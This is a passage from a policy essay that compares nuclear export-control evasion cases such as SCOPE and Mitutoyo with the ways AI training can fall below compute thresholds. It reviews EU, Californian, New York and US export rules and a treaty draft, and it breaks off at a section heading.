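| Ten suppliers, 6% each, no sharing | 6% |
| Ten suppliers, 6% each, half of refusals shared at once | 18% |
| Ten suppliers, 6% each, all refusals shared, but too late for the next two suppliers | 20% |
| Ten suppliers, 6% each, all refusals shared at once | 28% |

These results assume that suppliers decide independently, that pumps already shipped can't be recovered, that every later supplier obeys a warning, and that the buyer doesn't take a refused order to an eleventh supplier. If the buyer did, and nobody shared refusals, it would eventually get nearly all its pumps.

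The most doubtful assumption is that an order a tenth the size is a tenth as likely to be refused. If the buyer's name is the cause of suspicion, each supplier might refuse an order for ten pumps as readily as an order for a hundred. With a 60 per cent chance of refusal at each supplier, dividing the order would gain the buyer nothing on average, and if the first refusal stopped the remaining orders, the expected share blocked would rise to 93 per cent. A buyer who divides an order therefore has good reason to hide its identity as well. Doing so also makes shared refusals less effective, because a warning about one trading company is of little use to a supplier dealing with another. The 28 per cent estimate is therefore probably too high for a buyer with ten front companies.

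The figures also assume that every pump is equally useful. This is reasonable for a buyer who divides an order by quantity, since ninety pumps are nearly as good as a hundred. A buyer who divides it by component may need every part. If ten suppliers each make a different essential part and each refuses with a probability of 6 per cent, the chance that at least one part is missing is 46 per cent, even if nobody shares information. The buyer can look for another source, but a single refusal can hold up the whole project in the meantime.

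### Who hears about a refusal

On these figures, telling other suppliers about a refusal would block far more pumps than making each supplier modestly more vigilant. If ten suppliers doubled their chance of refusing from 6 to 12 per cent but did not share their refusals, they would block only 12 per cent of the pumps.

The NSG has many of the procedures needed for this. The United States runs an information-sharing system for the members, and their licensing and enforcement experts hold meetings, according to the official history published by the IAEA. Under the guidelines, licensing officials should also consider whether a supplier has already refused the end user. The 2016 text of the trigger-list guidelines calls for particular restraint in selling sensitive nuclear plants and materials to a state if more than one government has an active refusal of dual-use goods against organisations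 there.

Members should consult one another about refusals of listed goods, but paragraph 5 only encourages them to share refusals of unlisted ones. This is backwards, because information about refusals is more useful when the goods are unlisted. An official already knows that a listed lathe matters because it is on the list, but has little to judge an unlisted pump by except the buyer's history, and an earlier refusal elsewhere may be the most telling part of that history.

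The drawback of sharing refusals is that mistakes spread. Suppose each of ten suppliers has a 1 per cent chance (again an invented figure) of refusing an innocent buyer. Without sharing, the buyer loses 1 per cent of its order on average. If the first refusal stops every later sale, the loss rises to about 5 per cent. The rule for listed goods limits this damage because it requires a government to consult before it approves a sale but doesn't forbid the sale. The second government may learn that the first had mistaken the buyer for someone else. A similar duty to consult would suit unlisted goods better than an automatic ban. The EU already has a version of this duty among its members.

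Even a binding rule of this kind would miss many refusals, because it would cover only government decisions. A company that turns down an odd order usually has no reason to tell anyone. Knowing about the Wyoming supplier's refusal would have helped the manufacturer of the couplers, but nothing in Leahy and Stricker's account suggests that the manufacturer heard of it. Even the EU's duty to notify doesn't apply to a firm that declines an order because of a bad feeling. Authorities could make reporting easier, for instance by accepting a short message about a declined enquiry without opening a case against the company that sent it.

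Bauer and Bromley recommended in 2019 that EU states create a forum for exchanging information on enforcement and improve the links between existing channels. This would help within the EU, but it would do nothing about orders placed in a country outside both the EU and the NSG. The Khan network used such a country.

### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship BBC China in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held gas centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with the logo of SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company. The main public account of how the parts got there is a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). It warrants some caution because it clears both the company and Malaysia and points repeatedly to Europeans.

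According to the police, the middlemen who supplied Khan's customers used companies in several countries to obscure where the components came from. Some suppliers seem to have known what they were making, but others didn't because the parts resembled those used in oil drilling or water treatment. B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman based in Dubai, brought SCOPE what looked like an order for the oil and gas industry. The factory had about thirty permanent staff. It bought 300 tonnes of aluminium that wasn't on any control list, made fourteen types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments, the last in August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the time.

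The purchase was divided by component and country, and to some extent by supplier, but hardly by quantity. The police list of seized items adds up to more than 25,000 parts of nine kinds, so a quantity limit would not have been the obstacle. The factory did not have the rest of the machine. Malaysia's nuclear regulator concluded from photographs that nobody could assign the parts a definite use without knowing all or much of the assembly they belonged to. Experts with the parts in hand and a centrifuge drawing might have done better, but SCOPE's staff had neither the training nor a drawing of the whole machine.

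The technical consultant whom Tahir had sent did act oddly in one way. When a component was finished, he took back the drawing and erased the files from the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. Under a suspicion standard like Austria's or Britain's, an authority could have argued that so much secrecy over supposed oil parts was a reason to ask questions. That argument would have been debatable, because plenty of honest customers guard their designs.

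The Malaysian police concluded that the country's nuclear licensing act had no provision for controlling the parts and that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia was also not in the NSG. In a member state, the trigger list could have covered some of the parts, and a catch-all clause could have covered the plain aluminium. Because the work was divided among countries, the parts were made in one where neither rule applied.

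A Malaysian catch-all clause might not have stopped the sale by itself. If the company's managers were unaware of the use, as the police found, a clause based on knowledge would have left them free to ship. The government could have sent a notice, but only if it knew about the order. By the police account, American and British intelligence officers first briefed the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure and about three months after the last shipment. Other governments had the information earlier. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that a US State Department spokesman confirmed that intelligence had led to the diversion of the ship. The agencies may have preferred to follow the parts to see where they went, and this time the parts were caught, though not through export licensing.

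The seizure also may not have stopped deliveries from other suppliers. Tahir, who was under investigation, told the police that a Turkish supplier's goods on the same ship had reached Libya, and that a further consignment of electrical equipment from Turkey arrived after leaving Dubai two weeks later. However, the seized containers held none of the rotating parts a centrifuge needs to enrich uranium, and the police insisted that SCOPE couldn't make them. Libya needed to get those parts elsewhere, which gave governments another chance to stop the project.

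### Measuring machines declared below the figure

SCOPE also appears in a case that did not involve a divided order. According to Toki and Lieggi, the Japanese company Mitutoyo sent two precision measuring machines through its Singapore subsidiary to SCOPE in 2001, and Tahir then moved them to Libya. Such machines can check the dimensions of centrifuge parts. IAEA inspectors later found at least one of the two in Libya.

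Mitutoyo concealed that the machines were accurate enough to need a licence. The Japan Times' *METI submits criminal complaint on Mitutoyo* (2006) reported that METI suspected the company of misdescribing what the two machines could do to get around export checks. Lieggi and Toki, in *The Mitutoyo Case*, trace the practice to 1993, when Japan refused the company a licence to sell measuring machines to Iran. In response, its leaders set up a committee to find ways around the controls. The company developed software that made its machines appear less accurate than they were, so even a customs officer who tested one could have got a figure below the threshold. Investigators estimated that Mitutoyo exported as many as 10,000 machines this way over about ten years, most of them probably to civilian users.

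Mitutoyo's machines only appeared to fall short of their control parameter, whereas the 1,900-megapascal maraging steel actually fell short of its own. The control list already required a licence for every machine the company disguised, whoever the customer was, so a wider clause would have added no duty that the company wasn't already breaking. The controls lacked a reliable measurement by somebody other than the seller.

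The catch-all clause is at best a second line of defence here. It applies at any level of accuracy, so a false figure doesn't release an exporter from it. But Japan introduced its catch-all control only in April 2002, after the machines had left for Malaysia. Even if the control had been in force, officials would have seen a Japanese manufacturer shipping apparently modest equipment to its own subsidiary in Singapore. The judge at the criminal trial agreed with the prosecution that the executives were well aware that their machines could end up in nuclear weapons programmes, but nobody outside the company had reason to think so at the time of the export.

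Lieggi and Toki report that in July 2005, more than a year after inspectors had found its equipment in Libya, Mitutoyo used the software again to export three machines to Singapore. In June 2007 the court gave four former executives suspended sentences and fined the company ¥45 million, about 0.04 per cent of its sales in the year to March 2006. The government banned the company from exporting anything from Japan for six months, and certain measuring machines for another two and a half years, with exceptions for approved customers. The ban hurt the company more than the fine did, because about 70 per cent of its business came from exports.

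A similar case soon followed. In July 2008 police raided Horkos, a toolmaker in Hiroshima, on suspicion that it had exported more than 200 machine tools over two years by declaring them as lower-performance models. The Shinshu University document records that the company had falsified its measurement data. Four employees received suspended prison sentences in July 2009, and the court fined the company ¥47 million. METI stopped all the company's exports for five months, a shorter ban than it gave any of the three companies that had ignored a catch-all notice. Horkos employees reportedly told the police that licences took a long time to be approved, according to King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer*. If that was the real motive, faster licensing for ordinary customers might have prevented more of these false declarations than a broader control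 would have.

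## What a compute trigger leaves below it

Mitutoyo hid the fact that its measuring machines were accurate enough to need a licence, but AI developers can stay below a compute trigger without hiding anything. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company, which makes the Claude models, had trained most of the models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). California's law on advanced AI applies only above that figure.

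A compute trigger uses compute as a proxy for how powerful a model is, so it fails when someone builds a powerful model without reaching the threshold. A developer can do this by getting more out of each operation, by doing work that the rules don't count, or by deliberately dividing one training effort into parts. Each of these calls for a different remedy, and a treaty clause written for one may do nothing about the others.

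### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan discusses some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities when they came out, and says that many of them used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute these models used. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

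These models appear to fall below California's compute threshold even when compute is counted as California counts it. Developers train a model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, or rewarding the model for good answers. A figure that left out post-training would understate the compute used, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes it. California also counts both stages, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick.

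Because of the word "most", the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. If they did, the trigger still covers those models, and Anthropic is still a developer of models above the threshold. A smaller company that trained only the efficient kind of model would escape the trigger altogether. Coverage also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls below 10²⁶ but is nine times over the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

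### The arithmetic of efficiency

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result takes C₀ operations today and methods improve by a factor g each year, the same result after t years takes

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year (g = 6), a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. It will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

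The table shows how much depends on the rate. The threefold and tenfold rows are assumptions for comparison, not estimates from Ho and colleagues.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |

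After three years, the threefold and tenfold rows differ by a factor of 37, so the sixfold rate is too uncertain to use for setting a figure several years ahead.

There are good reasons to doubt the sixfold rate. Any such estimate relates models' abilities to the compute that went into them, and developers rarely publish the compute. Kaplan's remark that outsiders overestimated Claude's compute could mean that the true gain is faster than sixfold, if they overestimated recent models by a larger proportion than older ones. If the proportion was the same for all models, the rate doesn't change. The sixfold figure is also an average over many abilities. The compute needed for the ability that most worries a regulator, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, could fall faster or more slowly.

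The estimate also dates from 2025, and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, seems to have started falling faster since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On OpenAI's measure, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

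Multiplying the sixfold gain by seven would be a mistake, because loss can fall through more compute as well as better methods, and only better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of what the models can do didn't speed up as much. Nesov guesses that the methods that arrived in 2026 give a smaller saving, about threefold. If so, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with the older methods would still take 10²⁶ with the new ones.

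Even the slower rates would let far more organisations afford the same result within two years. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then costs about $140 million. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the same result costs about $4 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

backslashN worries about what this means for international agreements, especially proposals that would let developers publish better algorithms on the theory that inspectors were watching every computer cluster large enough to use them. Each published improvement shrinks the cluster that somebody needs. Another reply in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than such proposals assume, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities really take, which nobody has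 established.

### When to revise the figure

A developer that stays below the compute threshold because it is efficient has done nothing wrong, and a regulator who questioned it further would find no prohibited purpose. If its models are still the kind lawmakers wanted to govern, the threshold is out of date and they should revise it, as the nuclear suppliers did when they raised the diameter limit for centrifuge rotors.

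Revision has been slow so far. A US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and California uses the same number three years later. If training becomes three to six times more efficient each year, then after three years a model just under an unchanged threshold could be as good as one that would have needed 27 to 216 times as much compute when the order came out.

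Whether the figure should fall at the same pace depends on which dangers it is meant to address. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen stays just as dangerous when other models improve, so a trigger aimed at that danger would have to fall as that ability takes less compute. A trigger aimed at dangers relative to the frontier, such as a single company getting far ahead of everyone else, could stay where it is or even rise, because the leading developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models as well as cheaper ones.

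For an absolute danger, lowering the trigger soon becomes awkward. If it fell sixfold a year, it would be about 1.3 × 10²² operations after five years, which a university laboratory could reach for less than $20,000 at the rental price above. The rule would cover more and more harmless users, as export controls would if a supplier kept lowering the strength limit for maraging steel.

### What goes into the count

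A compute threshold means little unless the rule specifies which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job such as programming. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above California's trigger. If only pretraining counted, the same model would be 30 per cent below the trigger.

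Post-training can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The test settings weren't uniform, so small differences may mean nothing, but uneven settings don't easily explain a 12-point lead for the model with the worse pretraining result. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers into heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

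Counting post-training compute toward the trigger doesn't always catch a capable model. A stage of post-training can add a lot of ability with so little compute that the total stays below the trigger, as it can for a developer who trains efficiently.

When one developer builds on another's model, it is unclear whose operations count towards the trigger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to produce a frontier model with less training than the trigger. One is heavier computation after training. The others are fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding a trained model instead of starting again. Suppose one company releases a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and another downloads it and trains it for 5 × 10²⁵ more. The finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but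 if the count restarts with each developer, neither company reaches the 10²⁶ trigger.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer has a large "teacher" model write answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The teacher might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the student 2 × 10²⁵, which puts the student well below the Californian threshold even though much of its skill comes from a run above it. Counting all of the teacher's operations toward the student's total would also put a hobbyist over the trigger for training a tiny model on a few pages of chatbot text. But if none of them counted, a teacher trained before a treaty took effect, or outside its reach, could be used to train any number of strong students that the treaty did not cover. The nuclear suppliers have the same problem with the parts of a listed lathe, which they still have not agreed how to define.

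Distillation may also complicate Anthropic's disclosure. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8, one of the company's mid-sized models, learned partly from a larger one. If he is right, some of what looks like efficiency is compute that Anthropic counted toward the larger model.

Inference, the computation a model does when somebody uses it, doesn't appear in training counts at all. Ansari notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the former American one attached any obligation to it. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5 per cent of attempts. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

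1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The user pays 50 times as much and has to be able to recognise the right answer, but the number of training operations doesn't change. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation at the time of use. These figures are best read as an illustration, because the amount of training that extra computation can replace surely varies by task. Extra attempts help less with business strategy than with programming, for example, because advice is harder to check than a program.

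Adding inference to the training total would be a poor fix, because a model could pass the trigger by becoming popular, without becoming any more capable. A modest model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If a billion people each had it process 2,700 tokens a day, it would use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to pass the trigger. A limit on the computation spent on one task would address the problem more directly, but a regulator would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them.

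Research is the largest omission from a compute trigger. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. At the assumed rental price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 1.4 per cent of that. Serving customers must account for a good part of the rest, but some of it pays for experiments that make the next model cheaper to train. A trigger that counts only the finished model's training leaves out these experiments, even though they may have used a great deal of compute to make the model efficient enough to fall below the threshold.

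Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute among activities, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Companies would then have a reason to relabel their work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that would hold up even if companies did this. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave the company no separate allowance for safety research.

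Closing these gaps would take a better counting rule. Lowering the trigger from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would not settle whether a student model's total includes the operations used to train its teacher, and a clause about bad intentions would miss a developer that followed the reporting rules exactly.

### Training divided on purpose

Some ways of splitting up training avoid the trigger only because of how the rule is written. If each training run counts separately, a developer can stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and call the next stage a new run. If each company counts separately, one subsidiary can start a model and another can finish it. Counting all the operations used to train a model, whoever ran them, prevents both on paper, much as yearly totals for each recipient country do for uranium exports.

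Dividing the work among sites is different because it doesn't change the total compute. A model trained at twenty sites uses as many operations as one trained at a single site, so the law still applies. The developer gains only if nobody sees enough of the work to ask about it. This is the closest parallel to order-splitting, because the company that rents out one of the twenty clusters, like a supplier who receives an order for ten pumps, sees a job too small to worry about.

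Splitting a training run to stay below a compute threshold is harder than splitting an order of pumps, which helps regulators. Ten deliveries of ten pumps make a hundred pumps, but ten models trained separately on 10²⁵ operations each don't add up to one model trained on 10²⁶. Several sites training a single model have to keep exchanging results, which leaves evidence and wastes some of the computation. Whether splitting the run is worthwhile depends on how much is wasted.

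For *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator from published experiments and used it to model a wealthy developer that spreads its hardware among small sites while a government actively looks for it. The developer has two years, and each site stays below a very low registration limit taken from the strictest treaty proposal Rahman found.

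The study concludes that such training is feasible. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run credited with 10²⁴ operations, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Rahman therefore writes that a developer could evade the limits set by the proposed treaty, the EU and California.

That is right about the count but less convincing about the models. Rahman also estimates how much well-planned training at a single site would produce a model of the same quality. For the $3.8 billion project, the estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of California's threshold. The developer could therefore have trained an equally good model openly in one building without triggering the rule it spent billions to avoid. For the $31 million project, the estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's threshold. Only the divided run under a 10²⁴ limit produces a model that would also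 have exceeded the limit if trained at one site, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This gives some reassurance about high triggers, but no guarantee. Rahman says the assumptions about larger scales are mostly pessimistic for the developer, and that the techniques are still improving. Costs also rise much less steeply if each site can be larger. And the result comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to larger sizes than they tested.

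The results suggest that a low trigger is easier to evade by dividing a run, and efficiency gains give regulators reason to lower their triggers. At a sixfold yearly gain, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. On Rahman's figures, the hardware for a divided run of 10²⁵ operations costs less than a hundredth as much as the hardware for one of 10²⁶. A regulator that lowers its trigger to keep up with honest developers therefore moves it into the range where dishonest ones can afford to divide their work. A treaty with a trigger near 10²⁴ would need a way to detect small sites, whatever its clause on below-threshold activity said.

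Rahman's countermeasures are mostly ways to detect projects that are split across sites. They include protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining company accounts, and requiring owners to register computer clusters based on memory as well as computing speed. The first three don't depend on the size of any one site. A project worth billions needs staff who know roughly what they are working on, and somebody has to pay for all the chips even if they end up at thousands of addresses. A $1.6 million project may have only a handful of employees and make an unremarkable purchase. These three methods should therefore work best on large projects, where division is already least attractive, and small projects would have to be detected mainly through registration.

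### Telling the cases apart

Suppose a company declares that it trained its new model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and testers find it as capable as models trained with three times as many. If the company's records match the declaration and show one complete training effort, the company trained the model more efficiently and an inspector has nothing to correct.

The records might instead show another 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning that the company left out. Whether this is a violation depends on the counting rule. If the rule doesn't specify whether reinforcement learning counts, the company can claim in good faith to have followed it, and punishing the company would be unfair and difficult. The sensible response is to amend the rule and have the company declare the total.

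Deliberate division is the hardest to prove from one company's books, because those books may be accurate but incomplete. The inspector would need to connect them with another company's records, for example by showing that the same owner paid for both firms' chips or that one firm passed a half-trained model to the other. Even then, using several sites does not prove bad faith. Rahman cites work on linking large data centres because no single place could supply enough electricity, which is a good reason to spread a run across a continent. Evidence that the developer chose the size of each part to stay under a limit would distinguish evasion from a legitimate split. American officials need the same kind of evidence when they accuse an exporter of structuring its orders.

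## AI rules and treaty drafts that reach below a compute figure

Several laws and treaty drafts already cover some AI work below their main compute threshold, and most don't require evidence that a developer was trying to avoid the rules. European Union officials can single out a particular model. American state laws count computing operations that a developer might prefer to leave out, and American export rules apply to sellers who know their chips will help build weapons. The strictest treaty draft requires inspectors' approval for training runs a hundred times smaller than the ones it bans.

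### Designation by the European Commission

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the company can try to rebut this.

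A model below that figure can enter the class under Article 51(1)(b) if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the model's parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, test results, reach in the EU market and number of registered users. The Act presumes a high reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A model trained with less compute could therefore qualify because it does well in tests or has thousands of business users.

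A designation resembles the government notices that exporters receive, because the duties begin only when officials name the company's model. But officials send an export notice in response to a suspected use, while the Commission can designate a model without suspecting anyone. Designation suits the case of an honest developer who stays below 10²⁵ operations through efficiency, because the Commission can regulate the model without accusing the company of evasion.

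The power is much less useful for preventing a dangerous training run, because nobody can count a model's users or test its abilities before it exists. The Act's rules for general-purpose models also don't cover research models that a company hasn't yet put on the market. The power is unlikely to reach a very small model, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

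As of late 2025, the Commission had not publicly designated any model below the compute figure. Any later designation should appear on the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires it to publish.

### What the state laws add to the count

California's law applies above 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks). A company therefore can't restart the count by calling the next stage a new run.

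The law is less clear when two companies share the work. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 5 × 10²⁵, the finished product seems to be a "frontier model" under the law. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the law defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to reach the law's compute figure. Neither company reaches it alone, so on a literal reading neither has those duties, even though the model is above the figure.

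Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. In this case, the second company used five-sixths as much, so it would count as a provider. A company that used only a tenth as much would not, even if it had greatly improved the model.

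The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any student model distilled from one of these if the student's own training cost more than $5 million. At the rental price assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause covered student models trained with about 1/28 of the main compute figure but left out hobbyists.

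However, the June text applied its duties only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that only distilled models, spending $10 million on each, would have had a frontier model but no duties. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may not be in the act that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

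California's text has no such clause. A student is a new model, so its teacher's operations probably don't count as modifications of a preceding model. Both states cover more models by defining the compute total more broadly, and developers can still calculate that total. Neither counting rule covers a dangerous model whose full total is below the figure.

### End-use controls on AI chips

American catch-all controls apply to AI chips as well as vacuum pumps. According to a policy statement issued on 13 May 2025 (BIS, 2025), a chip sale may need a licence if the seller has "knowledge" that somebody will use the chips to train an AI model for a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

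The statement covers three kinds of activity. The first is exporting chips to anyone, including a company in a third country that rents out computing power. The second is a change of use or user for chips that are already abroad, so a data centre in Malaysia could need permission to take on a new customer. The third is help from Americans, including contract work and employment. BIS adds that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they haven't broken any American rules.

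The statement contains no compute figure. If a Chinese institute rents chips to train a model that simulates the core of a nuclear bomb, and the chip seller knows it, the seller may need a licence even if the training takes only 10²¹ operations, a hundred thousand times below California's threshold. The military-intelligence rule is similarly broad. According to Tongele and colleagues, it covers every item under the export regulations and applies to the military-intelligence bodies of ten countries, even when they operate abroad.

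A bigger limit is how much the seller can know. A chipmaker may sell to a distributor, which sells to a data centre, which rents to a customer, which trains a model for a client. The seller would have to know something about that client. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks the statement may make knowledge easier to prove, because it puts data-centre companies on notice that customers based in China could be training models for these purposes. But a warning about a whole country gives a seller little information about any one customer.

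The statement also concerns weapons and military intelligence, but a model can be dangerous without being meant for either. A company that trains a general assistant and sells it to the public has no prohibited end use, even if the assistant could help someone make a pathogen.

The catch-all rules behind the 2025 statement still apply. BIS issued the statement while abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. After BIS published further guidance on 31 May 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie advised data-centre operators to keep checking their duties under the statement whenever they took on clients or added capacity. BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, but the catch-all rules are older and never depended on it.

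End-use controls also apply when officials are willing to let chips go to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for such sales, including that no end-use or end-user control prohibits the transaction and that the recipient screens its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A government can use individual notices to control a chip that falls just outside the control list. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay within the American performance limits. In April 2025 the company told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the H20, or any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials began to allow sales again that summer. The H20 resembled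 maraging steel that falls just short of 1,950 megapascals, except that the government knew who made the chip and could contact the company directly.

### A new line for data centres

In November 2026 BIS added a control that depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. BIS (2026) says the control is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries.

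"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 of these chips. The rule applies even if the seller knows of no harmful purpose. It has an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably systems that suggest products or videos to users. A Chinese bank that rents 800 H100s for a customer-service chatbot is over the limit. The older end-use controls can still apply to a Chinese laboratory that stays under the limit by renting 700, if it is working on weapons.

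To guard against companies dividing a project among several sites, the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether officials might add those sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Such separation could be lawful, but it could also be the first step in dividing a large project among sites that officials would otherwise have counted together.

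The control also applies when a data centre changes its use after buying the chips. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence.

### A treaty draft with three limits

The most detailed treaty draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to adopt the agreement.

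The draft sets three limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report, approval or oversight |
| Above 10²² operations, if no ban applies | Advance report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²³ operations, on a model that has already had its main training | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

In the monitored range, a developer must hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. The inspectors check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse permission. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

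The separate limit for post-training deals with models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them. The draft instead treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and bans it above 10²³ operations. This limit applies to the modification alone, which makes it stricter than California's approach of adding new operations to the old total.

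The draft is unclear on whether several runs on the same model count together towards its limits. Each limit applies to a "training run", which the draft defines as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. If a developer trained a model in ten connected sessions, each below 10²² operations, an inspector could argue that the sessions form one process, and the developer could answer that they are ten separate runs, each small enough to be free of oversight.

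### How far sixteen chips can go

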